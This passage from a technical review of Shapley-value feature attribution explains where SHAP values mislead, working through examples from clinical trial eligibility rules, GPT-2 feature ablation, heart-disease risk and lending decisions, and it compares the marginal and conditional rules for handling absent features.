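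(The 2023 preprint prints γ²d² for the last entry, which can't be right. If all the features equal X₁, the predictable part of Y is γ(d − 1)X₁, with a variance of γ²(d − 1)². By efficiency and symmetry, each of the d features gets an equal share of that.)

Suppose there are ten features and every nonzero coefficient is 1. In case 2, X₁ is the only feature in the equation, but its LOCO value is 0 and its Shapley value is only 0.1. In case 4, X₁ is the only feature missing from the equation, and its Shapley value is 8.1. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that both measures can mislead.

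The value 8.1 is misleading if the question is whether X₁ appears in the equation for Y, or whether deleting X₁ would make predictions worse. But it isn't absurd as a measure of how informative X₁ is, because X₁ is a perfect substitute for any of the other features, and a model with only X₁ would predict as well as one with all ten.

LOCO correctly measures the effect of deleting any single feature in all four cases, but its values can mislead when several features are deleted together. In cases 2 and 4, every feature has a LOCO value of zero, but each zero holds only while enough of the other features remain. An analyst who deleted every feature because its value was zero would have nothing left to predict with.

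The problem also exists in a milder form, because in a linear model LOCO equals βⱼ² times the part of feature j's variance that the other features cannot predict. For a feature with a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.9 with one other feature, that part is 1 − 0.81 = 0.19, so its LOCO value is less than a fifth of what it would be if the features were independent.

Verdinelli and Wasserman discuss several repairs:

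- Dividing LOCO by that unpredictable variance recovers βⱼ² in a linear model. This is the version they recommend. In their simulations, however, ordinary random forests underestimated it, and the error grew with the correlation.
- A "decorrelated" LOCO asks what the value would be if the feature were independent of the others. It requires predictions for combinations that hardly occur in the data, such as a tiny apartment with six rooms, and there the model may be badly wrong. They call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain".
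- One can delete a feature together with its closest correlates, starting with the nearest and adding more step by step. If the loss jumps when a second feature goes, the two were covering for each other.

The last option seems the most useful in practice because it measures the effect of deletion directly, although the analyst has to choose which groups of features to delete.

Reyero Lobo and colleagues doubt that one should always correct for correlation. In a model of house prices, for example, the number of rooms and the floor area carry overlapping information. Correcting for the overlap lowers both scores, which is appropriate for measuring what each feature contributes uniquely but not for identifying which features are useful predictors.

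### When deletion and Shapley values agree

In an additive model under the marginal rule, a feature's marginal contributions are all equal, so withholding the feature changes the prediction by its Shapley value. For coin a in the model without the interaction term, the change and the Shapley value are both 2, whereas switching a to 0 changes the prediction by 4. Case 1 above gives the corresponding result for accuracy, with independent features and a linear model.

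A Shapley value can differ from the effect of deleting a feature even when the features are independent. Suppose a model multiplies d independent features, each with a mean of zero. The expected product is zero as long as any feature is unknown, so the prediction reaches its full value only when the last feature is added. As Kumar and colleagues point out, every feature then gets 1/d of the prediction, whatever its own value. But withholding any single feature removes the whole prediction, so with ten features the deletion effect is ten times the Shapley value.

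An additive model alone also doesn't guarantee that a feature's Shapley value equals its deletion effect, because correlated features share credit under the conditional rule. When marginal contributions can be negative, as they can for a single prediction, a Shapley value of zero no longer guarantees that the deletion effect is zero, because positive and negative contributions may have cancelled out.

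### Dropping rules from cancer trials

This last possibility matters in a medical application where the aim is to decide what to delete. Clinical trials admit only patients who meet a list of eligibility rules, such as those on age, earlier treatments and laboratory results. Long lists exclude people who might benefit and make it hard to recruit patients. In 2021, Ruishan Liu and colleagues described a method in *Nature* for finding rules that a trial could do without. Their software, Trial Pathfinder, imitates completed lung cancer trials using the health records of patients who received the same treatments in ordinary care.

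The players in this game are the eligibility rules, and the value of a coalition is the hazard ratio among the patients who satisfy its rules. The hazard ratio is the death rate with the new treatment divided by the death rate with the comparison treatment, so a ratio below 1 favours the new treatment. *The role of artificial intelligence in hastening time to recruitment* explains that a rule's Shapley value is the average change in the hazard ratio when that rule is added to the possible combinations of the other rules.

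Many common eligibility rules, including several about laboratory results, hardly affected the hazard ratio. *Harnessing artificial intelligence to improve clinical trial design* reports that only 30% of the patients who had received the treatments met the original rules. Relaxing the rules doubled the number of eligible patients and lowered the hazard ratio by 0.05.

Liu and colleagues read values near zero as a sign that a rule has little effect, but a value near zero isn't enough to show this. Suppose the hazard ratio is 0.70 with neither of two rules, 0.80 with either one alone and 0.70 with both. Each rule raises the ratio by 0.10 if it is added first and lowers it by 0.10 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of zero. Dropping both leaves the ratio unchanged, but dropping only one raises it to 0.80, which makes the treatment look considerably worse. The reported change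 of 0.05 is better evidence because it compares the hazard ratio under the original rules with the ratio under the full set of relaxed rules. This comparison tests the joint removal directly, though only in health records and not in a new trial.

Two later studies show why the joint comparison is needed. *Evaluating the robustness of an AI pathfinder application on eligibility criteria* applies a modified version of the method to nine trials for multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, and likewise interprets a value near 0 as "no significant effect". A rule became a candidate for removal if its Shapley value was at least −0.01 and it excluded at least 5% of patients. In one of the two databases, this removed about two rules per trial and changed the hazard ratio for death or disease progression by 0.12 on average.

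The largest change was in the imitation of the NIMBUS trial. Dropping four of 15 rules raised the number of patients from 113 to 282 and lowered the hazard ratio from 1.22 to 0.91, so the treatment went from looking harmful to looking helpful. The confidence intervals (0.63 to 2.37 and 0.62 to 1.36) are wide, so the change could be due to chance. The lower ratio also doesn't prove that rules with near-zero values mattered, because the procedure also removes rules with clearly positive values, which make the treatment look worse.

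Makgoeng, Gamalo and colleagues (2026), in *Data-driven trial design*, used the method for dupilumab, a drug against asthma and the lung disease COPD. Their outcome was the rate of flare-ups with the drug divided by the rate with standard treatment. They kept only rules with negative Shapley values and then recalculated the result for the reduced list:

| Disease | Rules | Patients | Ratio of flare-up rates |
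|---|---|---|---|
| COPD, all available rules | 29 | 4,333 | 0.51 |
| COPD, reduced list | 9 | 118,739 | 0.35 |
| Asthma, all available rules | 21 | 115,761 | 0.48 |
| Asthma, reduced list | 10 | 219,580 | 0.43 |

Makgoeng and colleagues describe the changes as smaller than 10%, but the ratio for COPD fell by almost a third. Although the confidence intervals again overlap, these figures don't support the claim that one can drop the 20 COPD rules without affecting the result.

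Part of the apparent improvement may also be due to selection, because both studies chose the rules and measured the outcome in the same health records. A rule that happened to lower the ratio in those records was more likely to be kept. Testing the reduced list on patients whose records were not used to choose it would settle this.

### Deleting features inside a language model

Researchers can delete features more cleanly in a computer model than in a clinical trial. In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) did this with GPT-2 Small, a 124-million-parameter language model that OpenAI released in 2019. Their features come from a sparse autoencoder rather than from columns in a table. The autoencoder is a second network that converts the language model's internal activity at one layer into a list of 32,768 numbers, most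 of which are zero for any given text. Ideally, each number represents a recognisable concept. To ablate a feature, Xie and Al-Moubayed set its number to zero, converted the list back into internal activity and ran the rest of the language model from there.

The texts were sentences from film reviews. The effect of an ablation was the change in how strongly the model favoured "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word. Because the translation itself introduces errors, the baseline was a run that translated the activity back and forth without changing any feature. The SHAP values came from two small classifiers, one linear and one a neural network, that used the same features to predict whether a review was positive.

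In a random sample of 20 features, the rank correlation between the size of a feature's average SHAP value and the size of its ablation effect was −0.05 for the linear classifier and 0.19 for the network. Neither correlation differed reliably from zero, though a moderate correlation could easily go undetected in a sample of 20.

The match looked better within single sentences. Over 100 sentences, SHAP values calculated for each sentence had average correlations of 0.41 and 0.35 with the ablation effects, while values averaged over the whole dataset had negative correlations. But SHAP values for a sentence reflect which features are active in it, and ablating an inactive feature changes nothing because its activation is already zero. When Xie and Al-Moubayed considered only active features, the correlations for the sentence-level values fell to 0.20 and 0.08, below the 0.29 and 0.37 for the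 dataset averages.

They also checked whether their set-up could detect a good match. They edited sentences so that the cause of a change in sentiment was known, either by removing the only emotional word or by adding a short clause that contained one. They then ablated features in the edited sentence to measure how much of the change each one accounted for. The correlation between these ablation results and the sentence's SHAP values was 0.54 when they had added an emotional word but only 0.25 when they had removed one.

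These results are a reason not to use SHAP values as a substitute for ablation, but they reveal little about the averaging over coalitions. The linear classifier is additive, so a feature's Shapley value is exactly the effect on the classifier of withholding that feature under the marginal rule, and averaging cannot explain the weak correlations there. A likelier explanation is that the SHAP values describe the output of a classifier applied to the last position in the sentence, while the ablations changed the language model itself, at every position, and replaced a feature's activity with zero instead of its average. A direct comparison of Shapley values with deletion would require calculating both for the same output, such as the difference between the language model's scores for "wonderful" and "awful", and replacing deleted features in the same way.

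## Reading a value as a what-if prediction: a heart patient's age

People who receive an explanation often want to know how the prediction would respond to a what-if change, in which one input takes a different value while the others stay fixed. A doctor may ask whether the predicted risk would be higher if the patient were older, and a refused applicant may ask whether a higher income would have secured the loan. In general, a Shapley value gives neither the direction nor the size of the resulting change in the prediction, although it can appear to because it has a sign and is in the prediction's units.

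### A 43-year-old with a value of −0.22

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026), in *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World*, imagine a doctor who uses a model to predict whether a patient has chronic heart disease. They trained the models on a public dataset of heart patients from several hospitals. The model outputs a score and classifies the patient as sick if the score is positive. The patient is 43, and age has a Shapley value of −0.22 under the marginal rule. Most patients of about that age have values between −0.3 and −0.1. A 53-year-old has a value of zero, and the values in the dependence plot rise with age.

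Three conclusions the doctor might draw do not hold in general: that similar patients have similar Shapley values for age, that this patient would have a higher predicted risk at 53, and that predicted risk rises with age.

The first one happens to be right for this patient, as the plot confirms, but it failed for a random forest with trees of unlimited depth. Among the 50 nearest neighbours of one patient, some people of almost the same age had positive values and others had negative ones. Shapley values have to add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction, so if a model's predictions jump between similar patients, at least some of the Shapley values must jump too. Nobody can tell from a single value whether a model behaves this way.

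The other two conclusions can fail even where the values look stable. Günther and colleagues applied the model that had produced the −0.22 to another patient and 50 neighbours, and the dots again rose with age. But when they varied only this patient's age, the score fell as age increased.

### Why the plot can rise while the prediction falls

A prediction is the sum of the reference prediction and the Shapley values of all the features, and a dependence plot for age shows only one of these terms. If age interacts with other features, changing it also changes their Shapley values, which may fall by more than the Shapley value of age rises. Günther and colleagues suggest that this may happen with exercise-induced angina (chest pain during exertion). Its Shapley value ranged from 0.3 to 0.5 among the neighbours who had it, so it also depended on something else, possibly age.

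A made-up model with two features shows how this works. Suppose the reference data contain four equally large groups of patients, with an average predicted risk of 20%:

| Patient | Predicted risk | Value of age | Value of angina |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, no angina | 8% | −5 | −7 |
| Older, no angina | 22% | +5 | −3 |
| Younger, angina | 26% | −1 | +7 |
| Older, angina | 24% | +1 | +3 |

(The Shapley values are in percentage points.)

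The Shapley value of age is higher in both older groups than in either younger group, so the dependence plot always rises from younger to older. Yet changing "younger" to "older" for a patient with angina lowers the predicted risk from 26% to 24%. The Shapley value of age rises by 2 percentage points, but that of angina falls by 4.

The 2-point difference between the two values is the average of two changes. The average risk for patients in general rises by 6 points, from 17% to 23%, while this patient's predicted risk falls by 2 points, which gives (6 − 2) / 2 = 2. With n features, the patient's own what-if change has a weight of only 1/n in the difference. The remaining terms are changes in expected predictions in which at least one other feature is drawn from the reference data.

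This calculation compares one patient at two ages. The dots in a real plot usually belong to different people, who differ in more than age. This is another reason the plot's slope may not match the effect of changing one person's age.

### A positive value at the top of the curve

Interactions aren't the only problem. A single Shapley value can be misleading about direction even when the model has just one feature. Kumar and colleagues give the example

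f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)²,

where x follows a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. A person with x = 1 gets an output of 2. The average output is 2 − E[(X − 1)²] = 2 − (1 + 1) = 0, so x has a Shapley value of +2.

This person can't get a higher score by changing x, because x = 1 already gives the maximum score of 2. Raising x to 2 lowers the score to 1, and raising it to 3 lowers it to −2. Reducing x to 0 also lowers it to 1. Because the Shapley value is positive and x = 1 is above average, someone might wrongly expect a further increase in x to raise the score.

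The value of +2 is correct as a comparison with the average person, but it doesn't give the slope of the curve at x = 1, which is zero. A dependence plot would have shown the slope, because a model with one feature is additive and the plot's dots trace the parabola exactly.

Global importance has even less to do with direction. If f(x) = −x² and x is again standard normal, the Shapley value of x is 1 − x², and its mean absolute value is about 0.97. x is important, but the output falls equally as x moves away from zero in either direction, and the best-fitting straight line is flat. *φ-Table* (2025) proposes a table that lists each selected feature's SHAP importance with a regression coefficient and its uncertainty interval. If the interval includes zero, readers should treat the direction as ambiguous. In the paper's real-data examples, some highly ranked features had clear coefficients,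 but others had weak or unstable ones. A bar chart of global importance would show both kinds the same way.

### Advice for a refused applicant

This kind of misreading can harm people who act on it. Consumer protection rules require lenders to explain their models' decisions, partly so that people can contest or improve the outcome. According to *Feature Responsiveness Scores* (2024), many companies comply by listing the features with the highest SHAP or LIME scores. The paper's lending experiments show that these lists can highlight features that wouldn't improve the outcome if the applicant changed them. Applicants can also be given such lists when they have no way to reverse the refusal.

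The paper proposes ranking features by responsiveness instead, which is the probability that a person can reach the target prediction by changing that feature. Suppose an applicant could move to any of ten equally likely savings levels, and four of them would lead to approval. Savings would then have a responsiveness score of 0.4, whatever the feature's Shapley value. If every feature scores zero, the applicant at least learns that changing one feature alone would not lead to approval.

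Kumar and colleagues doubt that a better reference group would solve the problem. Even if we compare the applicant with someone who got the loan, the effect of swapping one input is only one of the marginal contributions that the Shapley value averages. In the two-coin model, coin a has a value of 7 when we compare a = b = 1 with a = b = 0, but switching a alone changes the output by 10.

The one exception is when the case and its reference differ in a single feature. That feature gets the whole difference, so its Shapley value equals the what-if change. Comparing the younger patient with angina to an otherwise identical older one gives age a value of 26 − 24 = +2 points, which correctly implies that the risk would be lower at the older age. But running the model twice and subtracting gives the same number without the Shapley formula.

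A counterfactual explanation is closer to what the applicant needs. It describes a similar case that gets a different decision, for example the same applicant with a larger bank balance. It can still mislead someone who assumes it holds after other inputs change. Günther and colleagues imagine a 32-year-old with an income of $50,000 and a balance of $4,000, who learns that a balance of $14,000 would be enough. She plans to raise her income to $55,000 and save the difference for two years. By then her age and income will have changed as well as her balance, so the model may refuse her again, even though the explanation was correct for her original age and income.

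### A limit on what anyone can infer

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2024) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that, for sufficiently flexible models, no method of using Shapley values to work out whether a what-if change would raise or lower the prediction can guarantee doing better than random guessing.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores satisfy the efficiency axiom. It is linear if, in an additive model, each feature gets the score it would get if its function were the entire model. Shapley values under the marginal rule have both properties. So does integrated gradients, a method that adds up a model's slopes along a path from a reference input to the case.

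Bilodeau and colleagues treat the reading of an explanation as a hypothesis test. The reader applies a rule to the scores to decide between two claims about the model's behaviour near the case, such as "a higher age raises the prediction" and "a higher age lowers it". Sensitivity is the probability of recognising the first claim when it is true, and specificity is the corresponding probability for the second. Each is calculated for the model on which the reader's rule performs worst. Ignoring the explanation and tossing a coin gives a sensitivity and specificity that sum to 1. They prove that no rule based on complete and linear scores can achieve a higher sum.

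It needs two assumptions:

- The class of possible models must be rich enough to include models that behave in either way near the case and compensate for it elsewhere. Piecewise linear functions with enough pieces satisfy this, and so do moderately large neural networks.
- The reference data must include cases outside the neighbourhood in question. Otherwise, what the model does elsewhere would not affect the average.

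An example with one feature contains the main idea of the proof. A patient is 50, and the reference patients are 30, 55 and 80. Two models make these predictions:

| Age | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| 50 (the patient) | 30% | 30% |
| 30 | 40% | 40% |
| 55 | 35% | 25% |
| 80 | 45% | 55% |
| Average of the three reference patients | 40% | 40% |

In both models, age has a Shapley value of −10 points. But at 55 the patient's predicted risk would be 5 points higher in model A and 5 points lower in model B, which offsets the difference between the models' predictions at 80. Suppose a reader who sees −10 is asked whether the risk would be higher or lower at 55, and answers "higher" with probability p. The reader is right with probability p for model A and 1 − p for model B, so the two probabilities always sum to 1. Because Shapley values are linear, adding the same functions of other features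 to both models does not change age's value.

The problem would not arise if the reader knew that the model was a straight line. The average reference age is 55, so a value of −10 for a 50-year-old would then mean that risk rises by 2 points per year. Model B is possible only because the class of models allows curves.

Gajewski, Morzy and colleagues (2025) produced a similar effect with trained neural networks in *VARSHAP*. They simulated three groups of patients whose outcome was X₁ + 0.2X₂, then changed the formula for the third group only. For a patient at the centre of the first group, the SHAP value of X₂ went from positive to negative and that of X₁ grew. The same happened when they used the formulas themselves instead of trained networks. They regard this as an inherent flaw of SHAP, which is right if the values are supposed to describe the model's behaviour around that patient. If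 the values are meant to compare the patient with patients in general, it makes sense that a change in one group affects them.

The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues is a worst-case result. It proves that every rule fails for some models in the class, but not that such models are common among those trained on real data. Bilodeau and colleagues also tested attribution methods on models for eight datasets and plotted sensitivity against the false alarm rate. For some tasks, the curves for SHAP were close to the diagonal that random guessing would produce. A doctor who knows that a model's predictions almost always rise with age can do better than chance, but this knowledge doesn't come from the Shapley value.

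### Shallow and deep trees

In *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2026) ask a more basic question. Once we know the model's prediction for a case, can we learn anything more from the explanation about its predictions for other cases?

To make this precise, they start with a class of possible models and keep those that make the known prediction. Within this set, they identify the smaller set of models that also have the given explanation. They then draw a random sample of other cases. The explanation rules something out if the larger set can produce a combination of predictions on the sample that the smaller set cannot. They call an explanation informative if this happens with positive probability.

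By this definition, Shapley values under the marginal rule are uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. A decision tree sorts cases through a series of yes-or-no splits, and each endpoint, or leaf, has its own prediction. The Shapley values for a patient depend on the average prediction and on the predictions for inputs that share at least one feature value with the patient. A tree of unlimited depth can have a tiny leaf around each of the other sampled cases, small enough to exclude all of those inputs, so the predictions for the sampled cases can be anything without changing the patient's Shapley values. Seeing the explanations of any finite number of patients doesn't help.

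A tree of depth at most K has at most 2ᴷ leaves. A large enough sample can use up all of them, leaving none to match an arbitrary explanation, so Shapley values are informative in this case.

The negative result also holds for additive models whose component functions are trees of unlimited depth. In these models, the Shapley value of age is exactly the age function's output at 43 minus its average output. But the function can jump at any age, so knowing its output at 43 doesn't help predict its output at 44.

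The definition is strict because it counts only conclusions that are certain. Someone with good reason to think a model is fairly smooth may learn a lot from a few dozen explanations, but Günther and colleagues leave such probabilistic conclusions to future research. They also say that, despite their results, explanations can still be a useful rough guide for exploring data or debugging code. The definition is also lenient in one way. A tree of depth 20 can have more than a million leaves, so an explanation of it may be formally informative and still rule out very little. Günther and colleagues accept this, and describe informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a good explanation.

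### When the what-if reading is right

For an additive model, the difference between two dots in a dependence plot, under the marginal rule, is the what-if change. If the heart model were additive, changing the patient's age from 43 to 53 would raise the score by exactly 0.22, whatever the other inputs were. In their paper on explanation cards, Günther and colleagues illustrate this with a model made of 300 single-split trees, which is additive. Its Shapley values for age matched the change in the prediction exactly.

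Even in an additive model, only the difference between two Shapley values can be read as a what-if prediction. The sign of one value is not enough, as the parabola shows.

Few models used in practice are additive, but a model may be nearly additive among patients who resemble one another, and an analyst can measure how nearly. The procedure is to take a group of similar patients and calculate how much the Shapley values of a feature vary among those who share the same value of that feature. In an additive model, they don't vary at all. Günther and colleagues prove that if this variance is on average at most ε for each of d features, there is an additive model g for which

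E[(f(X) − g(X))²] ≤ d²ε,

where the average is over the patients in the group. The component of g for age is simply the average Shapley value of age among patients of each age. Each feature contributes an error with a mean square of at most ε, and in the worst case the d errors all point in the same direction.

The typical error of g (the square root of the mean squared error) is therefore at most d√ε. If there are ten features and the dots typically lie 0.01 away from the average curve, the error is at most 0.1. In the made-up example with angina, the variance is 4 for both features, so the bound on the mean squared error is 2² × 4 = 16, which gives a typical error of at most 4 percentage points. The additive model is in fact off by 4 points for every patient. It predicts that ageing raises everyone's risk by 6 points, but ageing lowers the risk for patients with angina by 2 points.

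So the vertical spread of the dots is a useful warning, but the bound covers only the average error over patients in the group. Changing one patient's age can create a combination of inputs that is rare in the group, and the additive model may be much less accurate for it.

### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues want whoever provides an explanation to do these checks and attach the results as an explanation card, which states in plain language what the reader can conclude. One example card, for a refused loan, advises the applicant to open a savings account and save 100 Deutschmarks. It adds that the advice still holds for higher savings, provided the applicant doesn't open a checking account, and that a new job or a different number of dependants may change the decision.

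The card for Shapley values is more technical. It defines a region around the patient that contains the 50 nearest neighbours, and it plots their Shapley values for each feature with a fitted curve. Two dotted lines form an error envelope around the curve. To draw them, one varies the age of every patient in the region and records how the prediction changes, which gives one line per patient. Each line is then shifted to pass through the dot of the patient being explained, and the dotted lines trace the highest and lowest points at each age.

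The doctor can read the plot as an approximate what-if curve if the envelope is narrow. When the envelope is wide, as it was for the patient whose score fell while the dots rose, the card displays a warning that the plot doesn't reflect how the prediction changes with age.

Günther and colleagues argue that such cards could help providers comply with Article 13 of the EU's AI Act, which requires high-risk systems to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output and use it appropriately. This requirement will apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from December 2027 and to those embedded in regulated products from August 2028.

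Günther and colleagues have not yet tested the cards on users, so it is unclear whether doctors would understand them. The region can also be broader than the word "similar" suggests. In their example, it includes men aged 29 to 62 with cholesterol levels from 157 to 325 mg/dl. The envelope covers only the patients whose ages the provider varied, so another patient in the same region could fall outside it.

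### Asking the model directly

The envelope, the most useful part of the card, comes from changing an input and rerunning the model. A doctor with access to the model can do the same for this patient, entering 53 instead of 43 to get the exact change in the prediction, or a series of ages to get the whole curve. This works even when age interacts with other inputs, because those inputs keep this patient's values, whereas the Shapley value averages over other people's.

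Bilodeau and colleagues likewise recommend defining the task first. They argue that once it is clear what someone wants to know, simply evaluating the model many times can outperform many of the more complex attribution methods. If the question concerns a whole neighbourhood rather than a single change, one can sample inputs at random from that neighbourhood. Their guarantee for this approach requires about 20,000 evaluations in their example, which takes little compute for a typical model of tabular data but may take a lot for a very large network.

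Direct queries can also test several changes at once. The loan applicant could enter an age of 34, an income of $55,000 and a balance of $14,000 together to see whether the plan would work under the current model. The lender would probably have to run the query, since applicants rarely have access to the model.

Some queries make little sense. If the doctor enters an age of 80 and keeps a maximum heart rate of 200, the training data probably contains no such patient, and the model's output may be arbitrary. The output is still what this model would predict for those inputs, but it doesn't show what would happen to the real patient, whose heart rate and blood pressure would change with age.

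## Reading credit as use: a feature that the model never looks at

Someone who audits a lender's model for discrimination may want to know whether the model uses the applicant's sex. Taking a nonzero Shapley value as a yes and a zero as a no is unreliable under the conditional rule for absent features, which can give credit to a feature that the model ignores if the feature is correlated with one that the model uses. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) introduces Shapley values as assigning relevance to features "according to how the model relies on them", and then defines both the marginal and the conditional rule, but this description doesn't fit the conditional rule.

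### One model, two answers

Suppose a model receives two inputs, x₁ and x₂, and returns x₁. Each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the two agree in 90% of cases. In the case to explain, both are 1. The prediction is 1 and the average prediction is 0.5, so the Shapley values of the two inputs must add up to the difference, 0.5.

| | Conditional rule | Marginal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected output, nothing known | 0.5 | 0.5 |
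| Expected output, only x₁ = 1 known | 1 | 1 |
| Expected output, only x₂ = 1 known | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Expected output, both known | 1 | 1 |
| Shapley value of x₁ | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| Shapley value of x₂ | 0.2 | 0 |

The two rules give different expected outputs only when we know only x₂. Under the conditional rule, if x₂ = 1, then x₁ is 1 with 90% probability, so the expected output rises to 0.9. Under the marginal rule, we draw x₁ from all the reference data regardless of x₂, and the expected output stays at 0.5. So under the conditional rule, x₂ adds 0.4 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, which averages to 0.2. If the inputs agree with probability p, the value of x₂ under this rule is (p − 0.5)/2, which is zero for unrelated inputs and 0.25, half of the total, for inputs that always agree.

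The 0.2 correctly reflects how x₂ helps someone predict the output, not whether the model uses x₂. Someone who doesn't know x₁ can predict the output much better after learning x₂. But switching x₂ to 0 would leave the output at 1, because the model ignores x₂.

A value of zero can also mislead, because the model may still use the feature. With the same data and the same case, suppose the model is 3x₁ − 2x₂. The prediction is again 1 and the average 0.5. The marginal rule gives x₁ a value of 1.5 and x₂ a value of −1, but the conditional rule gives them 0.5 and 0, even though the model subtracts 2 whenever x₂ is 1. The conditional value of x₂ is 0 because it averages two effects that cancel. Learning that x₂ = 1 before learning x₁ raises the expected output by 0.2, since x₁ is then probably 1 as well, while learning it after x₁ lowers the expected output by 0.2.

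A zero under the marginal rule does not prove that the model ignores the feature either. In a linear model, any feature that equals its mean gets a zero, whatever its coefficient. The only safe inference is that the model's output depends on a feature if its value under this rule, calculated exactly, is not zero.

### The causal argument for the marginal rule

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP values with the conditional rule and treated the marginal rule as an approximation to it. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue that the marginal rule is the right definition, and that attempts to improve SHAP by estimating conditional distributions more accurately make it worse.

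Their argument rests on Judea Pearl's distinction between observing a value and setting it. If we see people carrying umbrellas, rain is more likely, but handing out umbrellas doesn't make it rain. Similarly, observing that x₂ = 1 changes what we expect of x₁, while setting x₂ to 1 does not. Pearl writes "do" for setting a value. When we set the inputs in a coalition S, the remaining inputs keep their usual joint distribution, so the expected output is

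E[Y | do(X_S = x_S)] = E[f(x_S, X_rest)],

which is the marginal rule. The remaining inputs stay correlated with one another, and only their connection to the inputs in S is cut.

The formula would normally require knowledge of what causes what in the world. Janzing and colleagues avoid this by separating the true features of a person or object from the inputs to the algorithm. An applicant has an actual income, and the lender's computer holds a number in a field called "income". The intervention changes that number. The only causal knowledge we need is that the inputs determine the output, which is true of any computer program.

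The common name for the marginal rule, "interventional", is therefore too broad. The rule covers interventions on the model's inputs but doesn't show what would happen if the applicant earned more. The documentation of SHAP's tree explainer adds to the confusion by describing the interventional option as following "the rules dictated by causal inference".

The name "interventional" also encourages the what-if reading. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of explanation methods, describes interventional Shapley values as the change in the prediction that would result from setting a feature to its reference value. This is correct for an additive model but not for one with interactions, such as the two-coin model.

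Janzing and colleagues also offer numerical evidence from linear models, for which they regard βⱼ(xⱼ − E[Xⱼ]) as the correct attribution. Values under the marginal rule deviated less from this benchmark, both on simulated data and on measurements from smartphone sensors. The results show how much the rules can differ, but they can't show which is right, because the benchmark is the formula the marginal rule gives for a linear model.

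### Which axioms fail

*The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) gives another argument against the conditional rule. The Shapley axioms always hold for the value function, but people who cite them as a reason to trust an explanation are probably thinking of the model. Under the conditional rule, several axioms fail when restated as properties of the model.

The dummy axiom, the most important one for our question, requires a value of zero for any feature that never affects the model's output. The value given to x₂ in the first example violates it. The same happened with real data on 442 diabetes patients. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a Lasso regression, a linear model that sets many coefficients to exactly zero. It used only three of the ten features, but the conditional rule also gave credit to the other seven.

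They also consider demand monotonicity. If the output never falls when a feature rises, the axiom requires that the feature's Shapley value should not fall either. Their counterexample is the model 100x + y, with three equally likely cases:

| x | y | Output | Value of y, conditional rule | Value of y, marginal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 101 | −7.9 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0 | 100 | 16.1 | −0.7 |
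| 0 | 1 | 1 | −8.2 | 0.3 |

Raising y from 0 to 1 while x = 1 raises the output by 1, but y's Shapley value under the conditional rule drops from 16.1 to −7.9. This happens because y = 0 occurs only with x = 1, so y = 0 implies a high output. A reader could easily conclude that raising y lowers the model's output.

Two of their other objections are weaker. They show that two features can get different Shapley values when both equal 2, even in a model that treats them alike, such as x + y. This also happens when the features are independent, so it isn't a reason to prefer the marginal rule. Janzing and colleagues reply that the result makes sense because, if one feature is usually 2 and the other rarely is, the one with the unusual value explains more of the difference from the average.

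Their example of a failure of additivity depends on changing which features count as players. For the case x = y = 5, the feature y gets 22.5 in a model that returns y², nothing in a model that returns x, and only 13.25 in the sum of the two models. But they count y as the only player in the first model and x as the only player in the second. If both features are players in all three models, y gets 11.25 in the first and 2 in the second, which add up to 13.25. Additivity holds as long as the list of features and the data stay the same, because the conditional expectation of a sum is the sum of the conditional expectations.

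### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek, Lundberg and Lee (2020) argue that the right rule depends on the purpose. They recommend the marginal rule for explaining how a particular model behaves and the conditional rule for learning about patterns in the data, where giving credit to a feature that the model happens to leave out can be an advantage.

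For example, Chen and colleagues used data from a US health survey with 25,535 participants to train a linear model that predicts death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. They then included body mass index in the explanation, although the model did not use it as an input. Body mass index received zero credit under the marginal rule. Under the conditional rule, it received credit because it is correlated with the inputs, and the values of the other features shrank.

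To illustrate the case for the marginal rule, they trained a logistic regression on Lending Club loans. For each applicant, they ranked the features by Shapley value and set up to ten of them to their means, one at a time in that order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster when the ranking came from the marginal rule. This was bound to happen because the model is linear on the log-odds scale. Setting a feature to its mean lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's marginal-rule value, so no other ranking can lower them faster.

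Their example for the conditional rule is more informative. They took real measurements of gene activity from patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer, and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes out of 1,000, plus noise. They then trained a Lasso model and ranked the genes by global importance. The conditional rule's ranking recovered more of the 40 genes than the marginal rule's. Lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and the marginal rule gives the dropped genes no credit, even if one of them is the true cause.

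But the marginal rule achieved similar results when applied to elastic net, a regression that spreads its coefficients over correlated features. Elastic net took seconds to train, while the estimates for the conditional rule took six hours on a laptop. So even a researcher who wants correlated genes to share credit may do better to change the model than the rule.

Little dispute remains about how to tell whether a model uses a feature. Chen and colleagues themselves recommend the marginal rule for most applications of explainable AI, because the aim there is to explain the model.

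### Impossible inputs

The marginal rule also has a serious drawback, because it combines the known feature values of one case with values from other cases for the absent features. Kumar and colleagues imagine a dataset with two independent features, x₁ and x₂, and a third computed as x₃ = x₁x₂. If x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 3, then x₃ must be 6. But when x₃ is absent from the coalition, the marginal rule replaces it with values from other cases, such as −0.5. Such a combination never occurs in the training data, so the model's output for it may be arbitrary, yet that output is included in the average like any other.

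As a result, models that make the same predictions for every real case can have very different explanations. Suppose x₁ and x₂ now always agree, and each still equals 1 in half of cases. All four models below return 1 when both inputs are 1 and 0 when both are 0. The values are for the case x₁ = x₂ = 1 under the marginal rule.

| Model | Value of x₁ | Value of x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ | 0.5 | 0 |
| x₂ | 0 | 0.5 |
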